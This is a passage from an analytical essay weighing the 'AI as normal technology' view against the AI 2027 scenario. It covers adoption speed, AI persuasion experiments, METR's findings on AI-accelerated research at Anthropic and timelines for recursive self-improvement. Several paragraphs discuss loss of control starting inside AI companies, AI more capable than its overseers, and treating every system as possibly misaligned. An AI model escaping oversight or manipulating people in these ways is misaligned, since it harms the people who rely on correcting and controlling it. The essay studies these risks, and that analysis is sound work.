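Critics of this view argue that the boldest users of a technology, rather than the most careful, determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may hesitate for years over a sepsis program, but a study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures mix trivial and serious uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors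 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Figures can differ this much when surveys ask about different things, and neither shows how often doctors followed the advice.

The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point about who must adopt AI for it to become dangerous. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, understand the technology better than anyone and start using a new model as soon as they have it. The 40-year delay in electrifying factories is a poor guide to how fast a company that builds AI with AI will adopt it. The most serious gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a loss of control could begin in these organisations before the rest of the economy had adopted AI.

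According to the reply, teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently AI has learned from experience so far, which could improve. But even if AI could learn to drive in an afternoon, someone would still have to build the cars and get permission to use them on the roads.

The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since exceptional people keep surpassing earlier records. The 2026 experiments in which AI out-persuaded debaters and fundraisers support the AI Futures Project's view. But they don't refute the prediction about persuasion, because giving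 away part of a £1 bonus is barely against a person's interests. The experiments are stronger evidence against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that speed rarely matters outside tasks such as chess, because much of AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster.

An AI system is harder to control if it is smarter than the people and programs overseeing it. The AI Futures Project compares layered safeguards to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies use good passwords but also check whether their staff are loyal, and on this view alignment is the equivalent of that loyalty check. The analogy works only if AI becomes far more capable than its overseers, so this dispute depends on how capable AI will become.

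The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted speculative risks with nuclear war, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, some people thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. The Project is right that we shouldn't treat a risk as zero just because we don't know whether it is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that, since they want research and stronger defences, but they would give up less to prevent the risk.

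### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both sides signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody builds and deploys it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

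The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, all within the Forum's ten-year horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to require long experience in the real world, which laboratories cannot speed up. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The signatories agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted independent audits and agreed that a rapid jump in capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. A government could act on these points without deciding which side is right.

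One forecast that both sides shared has already proved too cautious, at least in mathematics. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, according to The Decoder.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the argument

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that readers can accept their economic argument without accepting their safety argument. The journalist Derek Thompson did roughly that in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI's effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action.

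Their answer, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), clarifies that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. The transition was difficult, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be exposed again. They argue that because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions can provide a little time at most, and that governments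 should use it to strengthen defences.

They also admit that governments have done little of this work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has found difficult. That makes their argument less reassuring, because a policy that would make AI manageable helps only if someone carries it out.

In his 2026 talk, Narayanan limited the theory more clearly, saying that all of it holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs. His example was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. The 2025 guide had already conceded that he and Kapoor are more likely to be wrong if this happens. He doubts that recursive self-improvement would transform the economy by itself, since a medical treatment, for example, would still need clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years. He worries that a future in which AI owns and runs companies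 would damage human dignity and democracy even if the AI had good goals, and he thinks preventing it will take politics as well as engineering. The normal future is therefore partly one that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to choose, and the gradual disempowerment argument is about the competitive pressure to choose otherwise.

The talk also presented new measurements showing that, over about 24 months, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose dramatically but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is "70% accurate" may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it only those. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, and then it would complete ten steps in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power).

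### How fast AI methods are improving

The best evidence of a break with the past comes from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* More computing power for training did not explain the change.

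METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). On that guess, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than 1.9. The 1.9 figure is sensitive to METR's choices, since other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and judged its staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such effects. If the figure of 12 were right, the models' much smaller speed-up would suggest that something else was holding research back, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that automating one step exposes the next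 obstacle. But METR found no sign of a bottleneck big enough to prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

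METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

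OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

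Not all of the recent acceleration comes from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models were an ordinary change in method. Another such change may or may not come, so the past two years are an uncertain basis for predicting the next two.

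Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all these results. They wrote in 2025 that their economic argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. But the results do undermine their expectation that AI's role in AI research would grow only gradually, and the judgement in their guide that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement.

### Better products, slow adoption

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing applications. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. This progress is hard to dismiss as success in exams, because clients had paid people to do these projects. But freelance projects come with a written brief, and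 much of an employee's work is finding out what needs to be done.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness.

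The two results are compatible, because a freelancer's client needs one acceptable product, while an employer needs someone who is rarely wrong about what matters. Epoch's test covers a single organisation with a high standard, and models that reach 82% of that standard may still save the staff a lot of time. The test is evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but it doesn't show how soon AI could.

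Adoption has changed least. In the 2026 survey of nearly 70,000 adults, fewer than 10% used generative AI for work every day. Programmers use AI more, with 47% using AI tools daily in a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, but Narayanan argues that even software companies have barely begun to reorganise. These figures fit his economic theory, but they are weak evidence about loss of control, which depends more on what a few AI companies do than on how often most adults use AI.

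### Does "long term" still mean ten years?

The effect of faster research on when a danger arrives depends on how much adoption the danger requires. Suppose a harm such as mass unemployment needs eight more years of progress in methods at the old rate and then ten years of adoption, so it would arrive in 18 years. If methods improve twice as fast, the first stage takes four years and the harm arrives in 14, still beyond the Forum's horizon.

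Suppose another type of harm also needs eight years of progress, but comes from a model that an AI company starts using internally six months after building it. Doubling the pace of progress would bring this harm forward from eight and a half years to four and a half, moving it from near the end of a ten-year period to the middle. Any further acceleration would bring it closer.

Some readers of METR's assessment expect much less time than that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet obstacles. One company's results over one year, with a wide margin of error, can't support a date that precise. But forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, so the same uncertainty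 is a poor reason to assume ten years.

Ten years remains a reasonable horizon for inequality, unemployment and the slow concentration of power, and may even be short, but it is too long to help planners much with dangers that could begin inside an AI company. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, around the end of the two-year period for which the Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th.
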